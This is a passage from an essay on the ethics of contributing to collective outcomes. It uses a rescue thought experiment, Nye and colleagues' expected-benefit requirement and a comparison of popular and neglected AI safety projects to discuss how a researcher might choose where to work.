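In one case, two people have been poisoned, and three rescuers can save them only by firing darts loaded with an antidote. Hardy needs one dart and Vulnerable needs two. One rescuer has just fired a dart at Hardy, another has fired one at Vulnerable, and the third has one dart left. It should obviously go to Vulnerable, who will otherwise die. But if we measured a contribution by how much of a sufficient cause it supplied, the third rescuer would have more reason to fire at Hardy, who is already safe, because one dart is enough to save him but only half of what Vulnerable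 needs.

The same mistake is possible in AI safety. Suppose a researcher can join either of two projects that would do equal good if they succeeded.

| Project | Chance of success without her | Chance of success with her | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90% | 90.5% | 0.5 points |
| Neglected | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

If she wants to be part of a success, she should join the popular project, where she has a 90.5 per cent chance of that. But she would do six times as much expected good on the neglected one. The neglected project would still be the better choice even if success on the popular one did three times as much good.

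Nye and colleagues also apply the requirement to symbolic acts. They compare spending one's free time criticising strangers on social media with spending it on a political campaign that has a real chance of success. They say that any reason there may be to make a useless gesture is much weaker than the reason to do something that could help. An engineer who resigns in protest, knowing that a less careful one will replace her, may be making a useless gesture. If she could have stayed and fixed a dangerous fault, resigning did less good than staying would have. If her resignation would persuade others to leave or a government to act, those effects count in its favour.

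The requirement allows for reasons of fairness, virtue or helping, as long as those reasons are stronger where a contribution is likely to do more good. But it is less convincing for harms that are certain to happen. If a victim will die whatever Tom does, the requirement seems to give him no reason not to join the killers. Nye and colleagues answer that in practice nobody can be certain of this, and that reasons are much weaker anyway when an outcome is nearly settled. Someone who thinks Tom should refuse even if he is certain needs another reason, such as Barry's. That reason could limit what people may do to prevent a catastrophe, while expected benefits guide their choice among the permissible options.

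Carlsmith's critic therefore raised a useful question by suggesting that he work on a treaty instead, though neither of them estimated how much good each job would do. Carlsmith writes that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.
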